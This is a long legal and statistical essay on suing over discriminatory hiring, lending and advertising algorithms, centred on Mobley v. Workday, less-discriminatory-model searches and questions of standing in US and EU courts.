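Most large discrimination cases have to get past *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*. The Supreme Court refused to let women sue Wal-Mart as a class because nothing tied together its managers' separate decisions on pay and promotion. The women had statistics showing that women earned less and won fewer promotions, and a sociologist testified that the company's culture made it vulnerable to gender bias. But he could not say whether stereotypes determined 0.5% or 95% of the managers' decisions.

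In 1988 the Court said that discretion can be an employment practice, as Kim and Eisler acknowledge, and *Dukes* did not rule otherwise. A passage in *Dukes* also helps claimants like Mobley. The Court said that if an employer used a biased test on its applicants, a class action for everyone the test might have harmed "clearly would satisfy" the requirement that their claims have something in common. Judge Lin quoted this passage in 2025.

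Her order concerned a collective action, which, unlike a class action, people must choose to join. The collective covers applicants aged 40 and over who, since September 2020, were "denied employment recommendations". She defined this phrase to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that either the employer received the result or the software rejected the applicant automatically.

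One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, extracts skills from a job posting and from an application, compares them and reports the match as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said this was not a recommendation, and that the collective therefore had no members. The judge replied that an applicant with a "low" score could count as a member, and left the parties to negotiate whether one with a "fair" score also counts.

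Workday also argued that the effects would vary from one employer to another. The judge said that this happens in nearly every large case and does not prevent a joint claim if statistics can prove the overall effect of a single policy. Workday objected that the collective was too big, saying that employers had turned down 1.1 billion applications through its platform in the period. The judge answered that widespread discrimination, if it happened, was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

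Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) calls this standard a "low bar" because the judge was mostly looking at allegations. Meeting it meant only that applicants could receive a notice inviting them to join the suit. More than 15,000 have joined.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to add class actions over race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed that request and asked the judge to break up the age collective. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two filings, which in effect argue that this case is like *Dukes*. The plaintiffs challenge Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a vacancy; and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features with different training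 data, that each customer switches them on and configures them, and that recruiters then decide whom to reject. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

The argument is fairly strong against treating the three features as one practice. Title VII lets a claimant treat a process as one practice only if its parts can't be separated for analysis, and software that logs results for each feature probably can be separated. The argument is much weaker against a claim about Candidate Skills Match alone, if every employer that turns it on gets the same matching model.

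The plaintiffs' own explanation for the bias weakens their case for a class action. They say some tools learn from each employer's existing staff. If so, the software may behave differently at a firm with mostly young employees than at one with mostly older employees, which leaves less of a single practice to challenge. The class action would be stronger if the bias were built into one model that the employers shared.

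### Separating the software from the applicants and the recruiters

In a 2015 housing case, the Supreme Court called for "robust causality" so that defendants are not held liable for disparities they did not create.

Mobley's rejections were enough to start the case, but they can't prove causation. An applicant with a 2% chance of success at each job would receive 100 rejections in a row about 13% of the time. According to the plaintiffs, who cite a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday Recruiting in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. With so many applicants, some will be rejected 100 times even if the software is fair.

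Workday makes a similar mistake in the other direction. It points out that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. But most applications fail whether or not the employer uses the features. If a feature cut older applicants' chance of an interview from 6% to 4%, the share rejected or ignored would rise only from 94% to 96%. Nobody would notice that difference from a few plaintiffs' accounts of their job searches.

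Still, comparing employers with and without the feature is a good idea if the expert has data on all their applicants. The best version also compares outcomes before and after each employer switched the feature on. The invented figures below are gaps in interview rates between applicants under 40 and those aged 40 and over.

| Employers | Gap in the first year | Gap in the second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
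| Switched the feature on between the two years | 3 points | 8 points | +5 |
| Never switched it on | 3 points | 5 points | +2 |

The software can't have caused the 3-point gap in the first year. The gap also grew by 2 points at employers that never used the feature, perhaps because the job market changed or different people applied. The remaining 3 points are the estimated effect of the feature. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that the gap would otherwise have grown by the same amount at both sets of employers, which may be false. For example, an employer might switch the feature on because applications have doubled, and a recruiter with twice as many to read may become less fair with or without software.

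An expert who has the individual scores can measure directly how recruiters respond to them. Suppose that 25% of applicants under 40 get an interview, compared with 20% of those aged 40 and over, a gap of 5 percentage points. The software labels 40% of the younger applicants "good" or better, and 30% of the older ones. The expert compares applicants whose underlying scores fall just above and just below the line for "good". These applicants are nearly identical, so a difference in their treatment is probably due to the label. If 30% of those just above the line get an interview and 18% of those just below it do, the label raises the chance of an interview by 12 percentage points.

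Software's contribution = difference in labels × effect of the label = 10% × 12 points = 1.2 points

In this example the software accounts for about a quarter of the gap. The rest comes from the recruiters' judgement or differences between the applicants. If recruiters ignored the labels, as Workday says its customers are free to do, the software would contribute nothing, no matter how skewed the labels were. The calculation assumes that a label has about the same effect on applicants far from the line as on those near it.

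The hardest part may be deciding which differences between applicants to adjust for. If older people apply more often for jobs that require a licence they don't have, an expert should compare only applicants who hold the licence. Workday raised this kind of objection in 2025. The judge answered that a claimant need not prove they were qualified at the first stage of a disparate-impact claim, but accepted that differences in qualifications might cause trouble at trial. Unlike a licence, "skills match" is an output of the challenged software, so an expert who adjusted for it would be guaranteed to find no effect.

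The plaintiffs do not seem close to having this kind of evidence. Workday says that their expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the discovery data do not include it. In 2025 the judge expected that graduation years would often be available as a substitute. Without a substitute, the plaintiffs will have no impact ratio for the only group allowed to sue together. Workday also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined. These are one side's arguments, but the judge should easily be able to check whether the data include age.

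### What validation has to show

Once the claimant has proved that a practice caused the disparity, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Employers usually do this with a validation study, which tests whether the scores relate to the work. The Justice Department now argues for a reading of these requirements that would demand more of claimants.

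Industrial psychologists distinguish three kinds of evidence, which federal guidelines described in 1978. Criterion-related evidence shows that people with higher scores do the job better. Content evidence shows that the test is a sample of the job, like a typing test for a typist. Construct evidence shows that the test measures a trait, such as attention to detail, and that the job needs that trait.

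A vendor could defend a skills-matching tool with content evidence, because the tool compares applicants' skills with those in the job posting. That works only if the job requires those skills and the software recognises them when applicants describe them in different words. A tool that has learned to find people who resemble current employees needs criterion-related evidence, because an applicant can resemble them without performing well. Suppose an employer hires 300 people without looking at the labels the tool gave them. If 80% of those labelled "strong" and 78% of those labelled "fair" perform well, the labels barely predict performance, and a disparity they cause would be hard to defend. If the figures were 80% and 50%, the employer would have a reasonable case.

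In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court showed how closely a judge may examine such a study. A North Carolina paper mill required job applicants to pass general ability tests. Shortly before the trial, the company hired a psychologist to compare employees' test scores with their supervisors' opinions of them. The Court found four faults with the study. The tests predicted performance in some groups of jobs but not in others. Supervisors had ranked workers without a clear standard. The study concentrated on senior jobs, although the company used the tests for entry-level ones. The workers studied were experienced and white, whereas the applicants were often young, inexperienced and nonwhite.

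All four faults are easy to repeat with a machine-learning model. A vendor that validates its product once, using ratings of one client's senior engineers, has shown little about whether the product is valid for warehouse applicants at another company.

Even if a score is valid, an employer may have to justify its cut-off. Philadelphia's transit authority required applicants for its police force to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, which far more men than women could do. In *Lanning v. SEPTA* (1999), a federal appeals court agreed that fitter officers might be better, but said the cut-off had to reflect the minimum that the job required. The authority won three years later with evidence that people who passed the run met other job standards 70% to 90% of the time, while those who failed it met them 5% to 20% of the time. Some courts are less strict, but an employer that rejects everyone below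 "good" should expect to be asked whether the job requires that rating.

Kim and Eisler think that algorithms make the defence harder, because the employer must explain why it needs these particular variables with these particular weights, and may be unable to do so if the model is opaque. This probably overstates the burden. A criterion-related study compares scores with performance and does not examine how the test produces the scores, so an employer could validate a model that nobody understands. Opacity hurts the employer more when the study is weak and it has to argue from common sense instead.

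Workday now stresses that the lawsuit covers thousands of vacancies at hundreds of employers and that they can't be judged together. That argument could work against the company at this stage. Title VII requires a practice to be related to "the position in question", so if Workday is right, it might need evidence for each type of job.

Age claims differ because the Age Discrimination in Employment Act lets an employer justify a disparity by proving that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court said that this does not require the employer to rule out better alternatives. The 15,000 people in the age collective therefore can't win simply by producing a fairer model. It may also be uncertain whether they can sue, because two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have held that the act's disparate-impact rule protects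 employees but not applicants. Judge Lin disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal the point immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

### Equally accurate models with unequal results

In race and sex discrimination claims, a claimant can still win after the employer's defence succeeds by identifying a less discriminatory alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. Claimants challenging interviews or written exams often had to propose something untested, but a claimant challenging a predictive model can propose another model and measure both on the same people.

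In this invented example, 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job, and half of each group would do it well.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selected from group A | 60 | 50 |
| Selected from group B | 30 | 40 |
| Good workers among the 90 selected | 70 | 70 |
| Correct predictions out of 200 | 150 | 150 |
| Impact ratio | 0.50 | 0.80 |

Either model gives the employer 90 people, 70 of whom are good workers. Model 1 misses 25 of the 50 good workers in group B and only 5 of the 50 in group A, while Model 2 misses 18 in group B and 12 in group A. Perhaps Model 1 relies on an unbroken work history and Model 2 on a skills test, which are equally informative overall but fail for different people.

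Computer scientists call this model multiplicity. Perfect models couldn't differ in this way, because they would all give everyone the correct result. But a model that is wrong about 50 people out of 200 could be wrong about any of more than 10⁴⁷ different sets of 50. Most of those sets couldn't result from any training method, but an employer has a choice of models even if only a few can.

In *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024), Emily Black, Pauline Kim and three co-authors argue that when a model has a disparate impact, there is almost always another model that performs about as well with a smaller disparity. Developers don't usually find it by accident, because ordinary training optimizes for accuracy and stops once the model is accurate enough. It is difficult for a company to call a disparity necessary if it hasn't looked for such a model. The article concludes that companies using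 predictive models in employment, housing and credit should have a duty to make a reasonable search for alternatives before deployment.

The duty would shift work from claimants to companies, which have the data and the staff. This may be a large change, because Title VII's text puts the burden of proving an alternative on the claimant.

The search itself is not exotic. A developer can train the model again with different variables, a different sample or a different random starting point, then record the accuracy and the impact ratio each time. A more direct method changes what the training tries to minimise:

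total = prediction error + λ × gap in selection rates

When λ (lambda) is zero, the model is trained only for accuracy. Raising λ shrinks the gap but adds a little error. The developer trains a model at each of several values of λ and plots the gap against accuracy. Often the gap falls substantially before accuracy drops noticeably, and a sensible company would pick a model from that part of the curve.

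Upstart, a lender that uses machine learning to assess borrowers, agreed with two civil rights and consumer groups to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model. The firm found lower approval rates for Black applicants and identified alternatives that would narrow the gap. In its last report, in 2024, the firm said that it and Upstart could not agree on how much accuracy an alternative could lose and still be acceptable.

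### Searching without the model

A claimant is in a much worse position than Relman Colfax was. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* describes what would probably happen in a case about a large model that screens written applications and video interviews. The claimant can't afford to train a rival model of the same size. The company says that its training data and model are trade secrets, so the claimant can't start from either. The claimant may then give up, even if better models exist.

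In the paper, Sarah Cen and colleagues at Stanford propose a way to prove that a less discriminatory model exists without building one. They start from the Pareto frontier, the set of models whose disparity can't shrink without a loss of performance. If the company's model lies on the frontier, no less discriminatory model performs as well, but if it lies well away from the frontier, many must.

Tracing the frontier for large models would normally mean training many of them, which costs more than building one alternative. Cen and colleagues derive a scaling law, a formula for how the frontier changes with the size of the model and the amount of training data. The claimant trains as few as seven small models, fits the formula to them, and calculates where the frontier should be for a model as large as the company's. For example, the company's model might have a gap of 12 percentage points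 when, according to the formula, models of that size can perform just as well with a gap of 7.

The claimant still needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of data used to train it. The test data should already be in the case, because both sides use them at the earlier stages. The company would have to supply the rest, but this is far less than the full model, so even a judge worried about trade secrets might well order it.

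The method is promising, but it isn't ready to decide a lawsuit. Cen and colleagues tested the formula only in small experiments on synthetic data. It held up when they violated some of its assumptions, but data on real applicants may violate others. The formula also covers only one measure of performance, a standard training score called cross-entropy loss, and one measure of fairness, the gap in selection rates. An employer could reply that its business depends on something else, such as how long employees stay.

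There is also a legal difficulty, because the statute refers to an alternative practice that the employer "refuses to adopt", and a point on a curve isn't a practice an employer can adopt. A judge might still treat the curve as grounds for ordering the company to search for a better alternative, or for doubting its claim that none was available, and either would help claimants considerably.

### Objections to the search

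A model that looks fairer in a test may not be fairer in use. If a developer trained 50 models that all had a true gap of 10 points, and measured each on a separate sample of 500 people per group, the best of them would show a gap of about 3 points by chance alone. Testing all the models on the same people would reduce this effect but not remove it. D-hacking is therefore a problem for claimants' evidence too, since a claimant's expert can search for a favorable result as easily as a vendor can.

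The obvious remedy is to choose the model on one set of people and test it on another. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* (2025), Benjamin Laufer, Manish Raghavan and Solon Barocas argue that without such fresh data the idea of a less discriminatory algorithm becomes unstable, because anyone who knows how past applicants turned out can design a rule that fits them with less disparity but fails on new applicants. They conclude that no purely numerical definition is adequate and that courts will have to ask what was reasonable.

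Whether an alternative is "equally accurate" is a matter of judgement for the same reason. An accuracy of 75% measured on 1,000 people could easily be 2 or 3 points too high or too low. A company that may reject an alternative for being half a point worse can therefore do so over a difference that the data can't reliably show. But if any loss within the margin of error is acceptable, testing on fewer people would make a larger loss acceptable. A court could avoid both problems by asking about the difference's practical effect, such as how many more loans would default.

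Cost is a weaker objection than it used to be for small models. A credit model with a few dozen variables can be retrained hundreds of times on an ordinary computer, and a vendor can spread the expense over all its customers. Retraining a large language model is expensive, but most employers' tools place instructions, filters and cut-offs around the model, and those cost little to change. Cost still matters legally, since four justices of the Supreme Court wrote in 1988 that an alternative's cost and other burdens are relevant to whether it would serve the employer equally well.

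The most contested objection is that the search uses protected characteristics, because a developer can't measure a racial gap without knowing or estimating people's race. Chien and colleagues note that some legal scholars consider race-aware design a form of disparate treatment, while others accept it with proper safeguards.

Title VII clearly forbids some ways of reducing a disparity. Since 1991 it has barred employers from adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs on the basis of race, sex, religion or national origin, so a company can't add ten points to every Black applicant's score. A model that never receives race as an input and applies one cut-off to everybody appears to fall outside this ban, even if its developer chose it partly because its impact ratio was higher.

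*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) worries employers. New Haven, Connecticut, gave firefighters a promotion exam and discarded the results when white candidates did much better than Black ones. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had passed, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. But the Court also said that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity.

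On that reasoning, the safest time to compare models is before anyone has applied, because nobody has yet earned a result that the employer could take away. Replacing a model in the middle of a hiring round, after seeing who passed, would resemble what New Haven did. A successful claimant would ask the employer to replace the model for future applicants, which falls somewhere between the two. *Ricci* seems a poor reason to forbid that, since those applicants have not taken any test, but the current Supreme Court is more hostile to race-conscious decisions than the Court of 2009 was.

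### How 15 US actions ended

Very few cases have tested any of this in court. Chien and colleagues searched legal databases and the web for US civil actions alleging discrimination by an algorithm and identified 15 as of May 2025, counting complaints to regulators as well as lawsuits.

Six of the cases they list had ended in settlements:

- SafeRent, over its scores for rental applicants.
- Rite Aid, over face recognition in its shops.
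- iTutor, over recruiting software that allegedly rejected older applicants.
- Meta, over its delivery of housing advertisements.
- Allstate, over credit scores that allegedly raised premiums for minority customers.
- New York's parole board, over its use of COMPAS. Prisoners alleged that the tool ignored how much they had matured, which hurt the chances of those who had been young when they were convicted.

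The cases against Workday, State Farm and Navy Federal Credit Union were still open, as was a complaint by the group Real Women in Trucking about Meta's job advertisements. In the State Farm case, homeowners allege that the company's software predicts more fraud among Black policyholders and so subjects their claims to more scrutiny. New York's investigation of the Apple Card had closed without finding unlawful discrimination.

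A settlement doesn't show that the algorithm discriminated. Companies settle to avoid expense and bad publicity, and claimants settle because they might lose. The 15 also aren't a fair sample of algorithms in use, since somebody noticed them and had the means to challenge them.

The payments were often modest. Meta's civil penalty was $115,054, the most the Fair Housing Act allowed but trivial for a company of its size. The changes to the systems mattered more. Meta had to stop using protected characteristics to target housing advertisements and develop a less discriminatory way of delivering them, and Allstate agreed to adopt a new scoring formula. Both companies replaced an algorithm without a court deciding whether the law required it.

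## Who has the right to bring a case?

An auditor can prove that an algorithm treats groups unequally and still lack standing, the right to take the company to court. In US federal courts, the standing requirement comes from Article III of the Constitution, which limits judges to deciding "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court restates the test in *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The claimant must have suffered an injury or be likely to suffer one, the defendant must be the likely cause, and the court must be able to provide a remedy. The injury must be concrete, meaning real rather than abstract, and must affect the claimant personally.

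The Court requires claimants to have a personal stake because it thinks judges should settle disputes and leave general supervision of the law to Congress and the president. It quotes Justice Scalia's blunt question to claimants, "What's it to you?" An applicant rejected by an algorithm can easily answer that, but testers, researchers and campaign groups often can't, even though they are better placed to discover the discrimination.

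### Rejected applicants

To bring a case, a rejected applicant doesn't have to show that fair software would have chosen her. In 1993 the Supreme Court let building contractors challenge a Florida city's rule that reserved some contracts for minority-owned firms. Their injury was that they could not compete on equal terms, whether or not they would have won a contract. An applicant whose score an algorithm lowered because of her age can make the same argument, though she would need to prove more to recover lost wages.

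The second part of the test is harder to meet if she sues the vendor but the employer made the decision. In the 2024 case, the U.S. Supreme Court said that claimants who blame one party for another's choices can't rely on speculation, and must show that the party making those choices will probably "react in predictable ways". The Court was discussing lawsuits against the government, but its reasoning seems to apply to vendors too. Mary Louis could easily have met this standard against SafeRent because her property manager followed the score rigidly, but an applicant whose recruiter never looked at the score would struggle to meet it.

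*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) addressed whether people can sue when a system labels them but nobody rejects them because of it. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, offered to check consumers' names for businesses against a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers. The software compared only first and last names, so it flagged thousands of innocent people. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car.

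Sergio Ramirez won a class action against TransUnion for 8,185 people, but the company had sent reports on only 1,853 of them to businesses during the relevant period. The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm from the false alerts in their credit files. It compared them to someone whose enemy writes a defamatory letter and leaves it in a desk drawer.

Hiring software could produce both kinds of claimant. If a tool gives older applicants low scores but the employer never uses the scores, those applicants resemble the 6,332. But if the tool ranks 500 applications by score and the recruiter stops reading after 50, the applicant in 400th place goes unread because of her score, even though nobody looked at it. A court that asked only whether a human saw the score would miss that injury.

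The right to sue also depends on the remedy sought. A past rejection can support a claim for money, but a claimant who wants the court to order changes to the algorithm must show that it is likely to harm her again. She can probably show this if she still applies through the same platform, but may not be able to if she has found a job and stopped looking.

### Testers

The leading case on testers is *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982). A fair-housing group near Richmond, Virginia, called Housing Opportunities Made Equal (HOME), sent Sylvia Coleman, who was Black, and Kent Willis, who was white, to ask about flats in two complexes. According to their complaint, Havens Realty told Coleman four times that it had nothing available and told white testers that it had vacancies.

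The U.S. Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Coleman could sue, although neither she nor Willis, the other tester, wanted a flat. The Fair Housing Act gives "any person" a right to truthful information about available housing, and Coleman had been lied to. She could sue even though she had expected the lie. Willis could not sue as a tester because he had been told the truth.

This ruling fits some AI systems better than others. A letting agent's chatbot that tells Black enquirers that a building is full would be doing what Coleman complained of. Tenant-screening software doesn't usually lie about vacancies. It recommends refusing an application, and the Court noted that the act's ban on refusals requires a "bona fide offer" to rent, which a tester doesn't make. (The same provision also forbids making housing "otherwise" unavailable because of race, so testers would have something to argue.)

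Employment testers have a less certain right to sue. In 1994 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to let testers sue an employment agency they had tested, partly because the agency was unlikely to harm them again. In 2000 a federal appeals court in Chicago let two Black testers sue an employer under Title VII.

*TransUnion* adds to the doubt, because the Supreme Court said in that case that being denied information you are legally entitled to is not a concrete injury if it has no adverse effects. Coleman's only practical loss was not being told the truth about flats she didn't want. Her case is still good law, perhaps because she also experienced discrimination in person, but it would be harder to win today.

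The Supreme Court took up this question in *Acheson Hotels v. Laufer* (2023) but did not answer it. Deborah Laufer, who is disabled, had sued hundreds of hotels because their websites lacked required information about accessibility, though she had no plans to stay at them. Federal appeals courts disagreed about whether she could sue. After a court disciplined one of her lawyers, she dropped her remaining cases, and the justices ended the case as moot. Only Justice Thomas gave a view on standing. He would have ruled against her because, unlike the housing law in *Havens*, the disability law gave her no right to the information.

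An automated audit looks more like Laufer's project than Coleman's, because one person with a laptop can check hundreds of landlords without visiting any of them. A judge may question how the results harmed that person.

### Profiles with no person behind them

A fictitious profile has no legal rights and can't be injured, so the claimant would have to be the person who created it. Suppose a white researcher creates a profile of a Black renter, and a chatbot falsely replies that nothing is available. The Fair Housing Act forbids false statements to "any person because of race", without specifying whose race. Willis, the white tester in Havens Realty v. Coleman, lost because he was told the truth, not because he was white. On that reading, the researcher was unlawfully lied to and can sue.

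The argument for standing is weaker if a program submits 10,000 profiles and saves the replies, because the chatbot has hardly deceived anyone. It is weaker still for a fake job application. Nobody has lost a chance of a job, so a court could easily find that the rejection caused no concrete harm.

Kim and Eisler, who want to let testers use synthetic profiles, write that this requires no change to substantive law. That is true of the rules on what counts as discrimination, but a tester with a strong result could still lose on standing. They consider standing secondary to the shortage of information. They are probably right, because a test can be useful even if the tester can't sue. A real applicant can use the results to help write a plausible complaint, and an expert can present them at trial.

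### Organisations that investigate

HOME also sued Havens in its own name, saying that the company's lies had disrupted its housing counselling service and drained its resources. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted this as an injury. For decades afterwards, advocacy groups argued that they had standing because they had diverted staff and money to fight a defendant's conduct.

The 2024 decision largely ended that argument. Medical associations opposed to abortion had sued the Food and Drug Administration over its rules for the drug mifepristone. Duane Morris' *Supreme Court Puts an End to "Resource Drain" Standing* explains that the associations relied on the cost of their studies, petitions and public education. The justices ruled unanimously that an organisation "cannot spend its way into standing" by gathering information and campaigning.

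Commentators disagree about how far the decision narrowed *Havens*. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, treats it as a major retreat. The National Law Review's *SCOTUS Update* sees it more as a clarification that the defendant must have harmed an organisation's core activities, not its advocacy. The second reading seems more accurate, since the Court distinguished HOME's case and didn't overrule it.

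This difference matters a great deal for audits of algorithms. A group that spends $50,000 testing a landlord's screening software has the same problem as the medical associations, because it chose to spend the money. A charity that finds homes for people has a better claim if the software makes its ordinary work harder, for example if its clients used to need five applications each to find a flat and now need ten because the software rejects them.

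A group can also sue on behalf of members who could have sued for themselves, such as older jobseekers whom a platform rejected. Justice Thomas questioned this practice in 2024, but courts still allow it.

Groups without standing can complain to a regulator, which doesn't have to show that it was injured itself but can decline to act. Chien and colleagues note that the Electronic Privacy Information Center urged the Federal Trade Commission to act against HireVue's assessment tools in 2019, and that the American Civil Liberties Union's foundation did the same over Aon's hiring tests in 2024.

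### Advertisements that nobody showed the claimant

People who never saw an advertisement find it hardest to establish a right to sue over it in federal court. In the Fourth Circuit case *Opiotennione v. Bozzuto Management Company* (2025), Neuhtah Opiotennione, a 55-year-old woman, was looking for a home to rent around Washington, D.C. Several property managers had told Facebook to show their advertisements only to people aged 50 or younger. She never saw the advertisements, bought a home instead and later sued the managers under local law.

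The court held that she had not been personally injured. She had not seen the advertisements, but the court wrote that "[m]illions of people could say the same," and many of those people were under 50. The managers had also aimed the advertisements at people interested in pets, luxury goods or the property site Zillow, and Facebook's algorithm then chose who within that audience saw them. She could not show that she would have seen them without the age limit.

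She replied that she had lost an equal chance of seeing the advertisements. That argument is difficult to make when each person's chance was small. Suppose that 500,000 people would be eligible without an age limit, 100,000 of them over 50, and the advertiser pays to reach 50,000. If Facebook chose at random, each person would have a 10% chance of seeing the advertisement. The age limit therefore takes about 10,000 views away from older users, a real loss to the group, but any one of them would probably not have seen the advertisement anyway. Suing as a class doesn't solve this, because the person who brings the case must have been injured herself.

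The contractors in Florida didn't have to show they would have won a contract, so it is not obvious why Opiotennione had to show she would have seen an advertisement. The Fourth Circuit answered that the contractors had been shut out of competing for something they wanted, whereas nothing connected Opiotennione to these managers except her age. The court's other reason is more convincing. Anyone could find the rental information on the managers' websites, but she had only scrolled through her News Feed and waited, and had made no request to them or search that anyone refused.

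A claimant who did search fared better in the Ninth Circuit's *Vargas v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). Rosemarie Vargas, a disabled Hispanic single mother in New York, sat beside a white friend while both searched Facebook Marketplace for housing with the same criteria. Her friend got more advertisements, in places Vargas preferred. Two of the three judges held that this was enough to give her standing, and that she didn't have to identify the missing advertisements, because her complaint was that Facebook had hidden them.

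One pair of searches is weak evidence of discrimination, because two Facebook users differ in much more than race. The dissenting judge pointed out that Marketplace also carries unpaid listings, to which Facebook's targeting tools don't apply, and that Vargas hadn't said which kind her friend saw. The majority thought those were questions for later in the case. The decision isn't binding precedent, but the Fourth Circuit distinguished it without criticising it. A person who wants to sue in federal court over hidden advertisements should therefore search for what she wants, ask someone outside her protected group to do the same, and keep the results.

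### Why state courts may hear the same claim

Article III binds only federal courts. States decide for themselves who can sue in their courts. Some apply nearly the same test as federal courts, but others let a legislature give people a right to sue without the kind of injury that *TransUnion* requires.

Courts in California reached different results in two similar cases against Facebook. Samantha Liapes, aged 48, had no life insurance and said she would have liked to see advertisements for it on Facebook. One advertiser had limited its audience to people aged 25 to 45, and another to men aged 30 to 49. A court dismissed a parallel federal case that her lawyers had filed, but in September 2023 the California Court of Appeal allowed her state case, *Liapes v. Facebook, Inc.*, to continue.

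Liapes sued Facebook under the Unruh Civil Rights Act, which entitles people to equal services from businesses. A claimant must have dealt with the business and personally experienced the discrimination. Liapes was a Facebook user, Facebook knew her age and sex, and the court treated advertisements as part of the service. It didn't matter that she could look up the insurers' websites, and did. The California Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to Outten & Golden's *Supreme Court of California Denies Facebook's Request to Review Liapes v. Facebook*.

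The law professor Eric Goldman objects in *Does California's Anti-Discrimination Law Ban Ad Targeting?* (2023) that nobody plausibly shops for insurance by waiting for advertisements. The Fourth Circuit relied on much the same point when it rejected Opiotennione's claim. Goldman's objection would be a good argument for low damages in Liapes's case, but it doesn't show that Facebook gave her an equal service.

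The two cases differ partly in the choice of defendant. Liapes sued the platform she used, whereas Opiotennione sued advertisers she had no dealings with. In October 2025 another California court rejected a 37-year-old man's claim against Woodbury University, which had allegedly aimed its advertisements at women aged 18 to 24. *Court Dismisses Discrimination Claims from Facebook User Who Didn't Get Wanted (?) Ads* (Goldman, 2025) explains the problem with his claim. He argued that the university helped Facebook to discriminate, but he alleged in his own complaint that Facebook's algorithm would have discriminated whatever audience the university chose.

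Washington, D.C., goes further than California by letting some organisations sue without any injury of their own. Under the city's consumer protection law, a public interest organisation can represent a group of consumers if it has a sufficient connection to their interests. In *Equal Rights Center v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), the D.C. Superior Court refused to dismiss a civil rights organisation's lawsuit alleging that Meta's algorithm steers advertisements for for-profit colleges towards Black users and those for public colleges towards white users. The judge accepted Black users of Facebook and Instagram in the District as such a group, without requiring the organisation to identify a user who had missed a particular advertisement.

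Brody (2025), in *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*, recommends local consumer law, such as D.C.'s, as a substitute for federal civil rights enforcement, which has receded. But Meta (2026) argues that the Consumer Federation of America lacks standing to sue under the D.C. law, in a case that isn't about discrimination.

State courts don't always favour claimants. Except in some disability cases, California's Unruh Act covers only intentional discrimination. Liapes could sue under it because Facebook allegedly used age and gender directly, but an applicant harmed by a neutral proxy such as credit history probably could not. A California court also rejected the argument that an organisation can sue under the act because it diverted resources to an investigation. That was in 1990, long before the Supreme Court turned against the same argument.

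A company can often move a large class action from state to federal court, but if it then persuades the federal judge that the claimants have no standing, the judge will normally send the case back to the state court. Justice Thomas predicted in his *TransUnion* dissent that the majority's rule would leave state courts as the only place to bring such class actions.

### Class actions and arbitration

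A class action lets one person sue on behalf of thousands of people, which makes it worthwhile for a lawyer to pay for experts and data. *TransUnion* made these cases riskier, because every member must have a concrete injury to receive damages. The Supreme Court has not decided whether a judge can approve a class that includes some uninjured people and exclude them later. It took up that question in *Labcorp v. Davis* but dismissed the case in 2025.

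Claims about algorithms can run into this problem. If software scored 10,000 older applicants and employers used the scores for only 6,000 of them, the claimants need records that identify the 6,000. If those records exist, the defendant will have them.

Arbitration clauses, contract terms that send disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, can prevent a class action altogether. Many also forbid joint claims. In *Epic Systems v. Lewis* (2018), the Supreme Court held that employers can enforce such terms against their workers. The labour scholar Alexander Colvin estimated that year that arbitration agreements covered about 60 million American workers, about 25 million of whom had also given up the right to join a class action. Job applicants may accept similar terms when they click through an online form.

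Proceeding alone is especially hard in a disparate-impact case, which depends on comparing groups. An arbitrator might not order the employer to produce records on other applicants. Even if the applicant wins, the award binds nobody else and may stay confidential, so the next applicant has to build a case from the beginning.

A government agency can sue even when a worker has agreed to arbitrate. In *EEOC v. Waffle House* (2002), the Supreme Court held that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could sue an employer and seek money for a worker who had signed an arbitration agreement, because the commission had not signed the agreement.

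### The right to sue in the European Union

EU law has no equivalent of Article III, and national law mostly decides who can sue. But the equality directives set minimum rights for victims and for organisations that support them.

The Court of Justice held in *Feryn* (2008) that discrimination can exist without an identifiable victim. A director of a Belgian garage-door installer had said publicly that the company would not hire "immigrants" because customers didn't want them in their homes. Belgium's equality body sued, although no rejected applicant had come forward. The court held that the statement was direct discrimination in recruitment because it was likely to put people off applying. It suggested that a national court could order the company to stop, publicise the ruling or award damages to the equality body.

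The directive allowed Belgium to let the equality body sue without a victim but didn't require it to, so an organisation elsewhere may not have the same right. An algorithm also differs from a public statement, because applicants don't usually know its criteria and so can't be put off by them. But the Dutch and French complaints about Meta's job advertisements show how useful it is to be able to bring a case without a victim. The campaign groups didn't need to produce a woman who had missed a mechanic's job, while Opiotennione had to show roughly that kind of loss and could not.

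EU law also protects some people outside the disadvantaged group. Anelia Nikolova, the shopkeeper who complained in the Bulgarian electricity meter case, did not say she was Roma. The Court of Justice held that she could still rely on the race directive because the high meters disadvantaged her along with her Roma neighbours. By that reasoning, a white applicant who gets a low credit score because they live in a mainly Black neighbourhood could complain of race discrimination.

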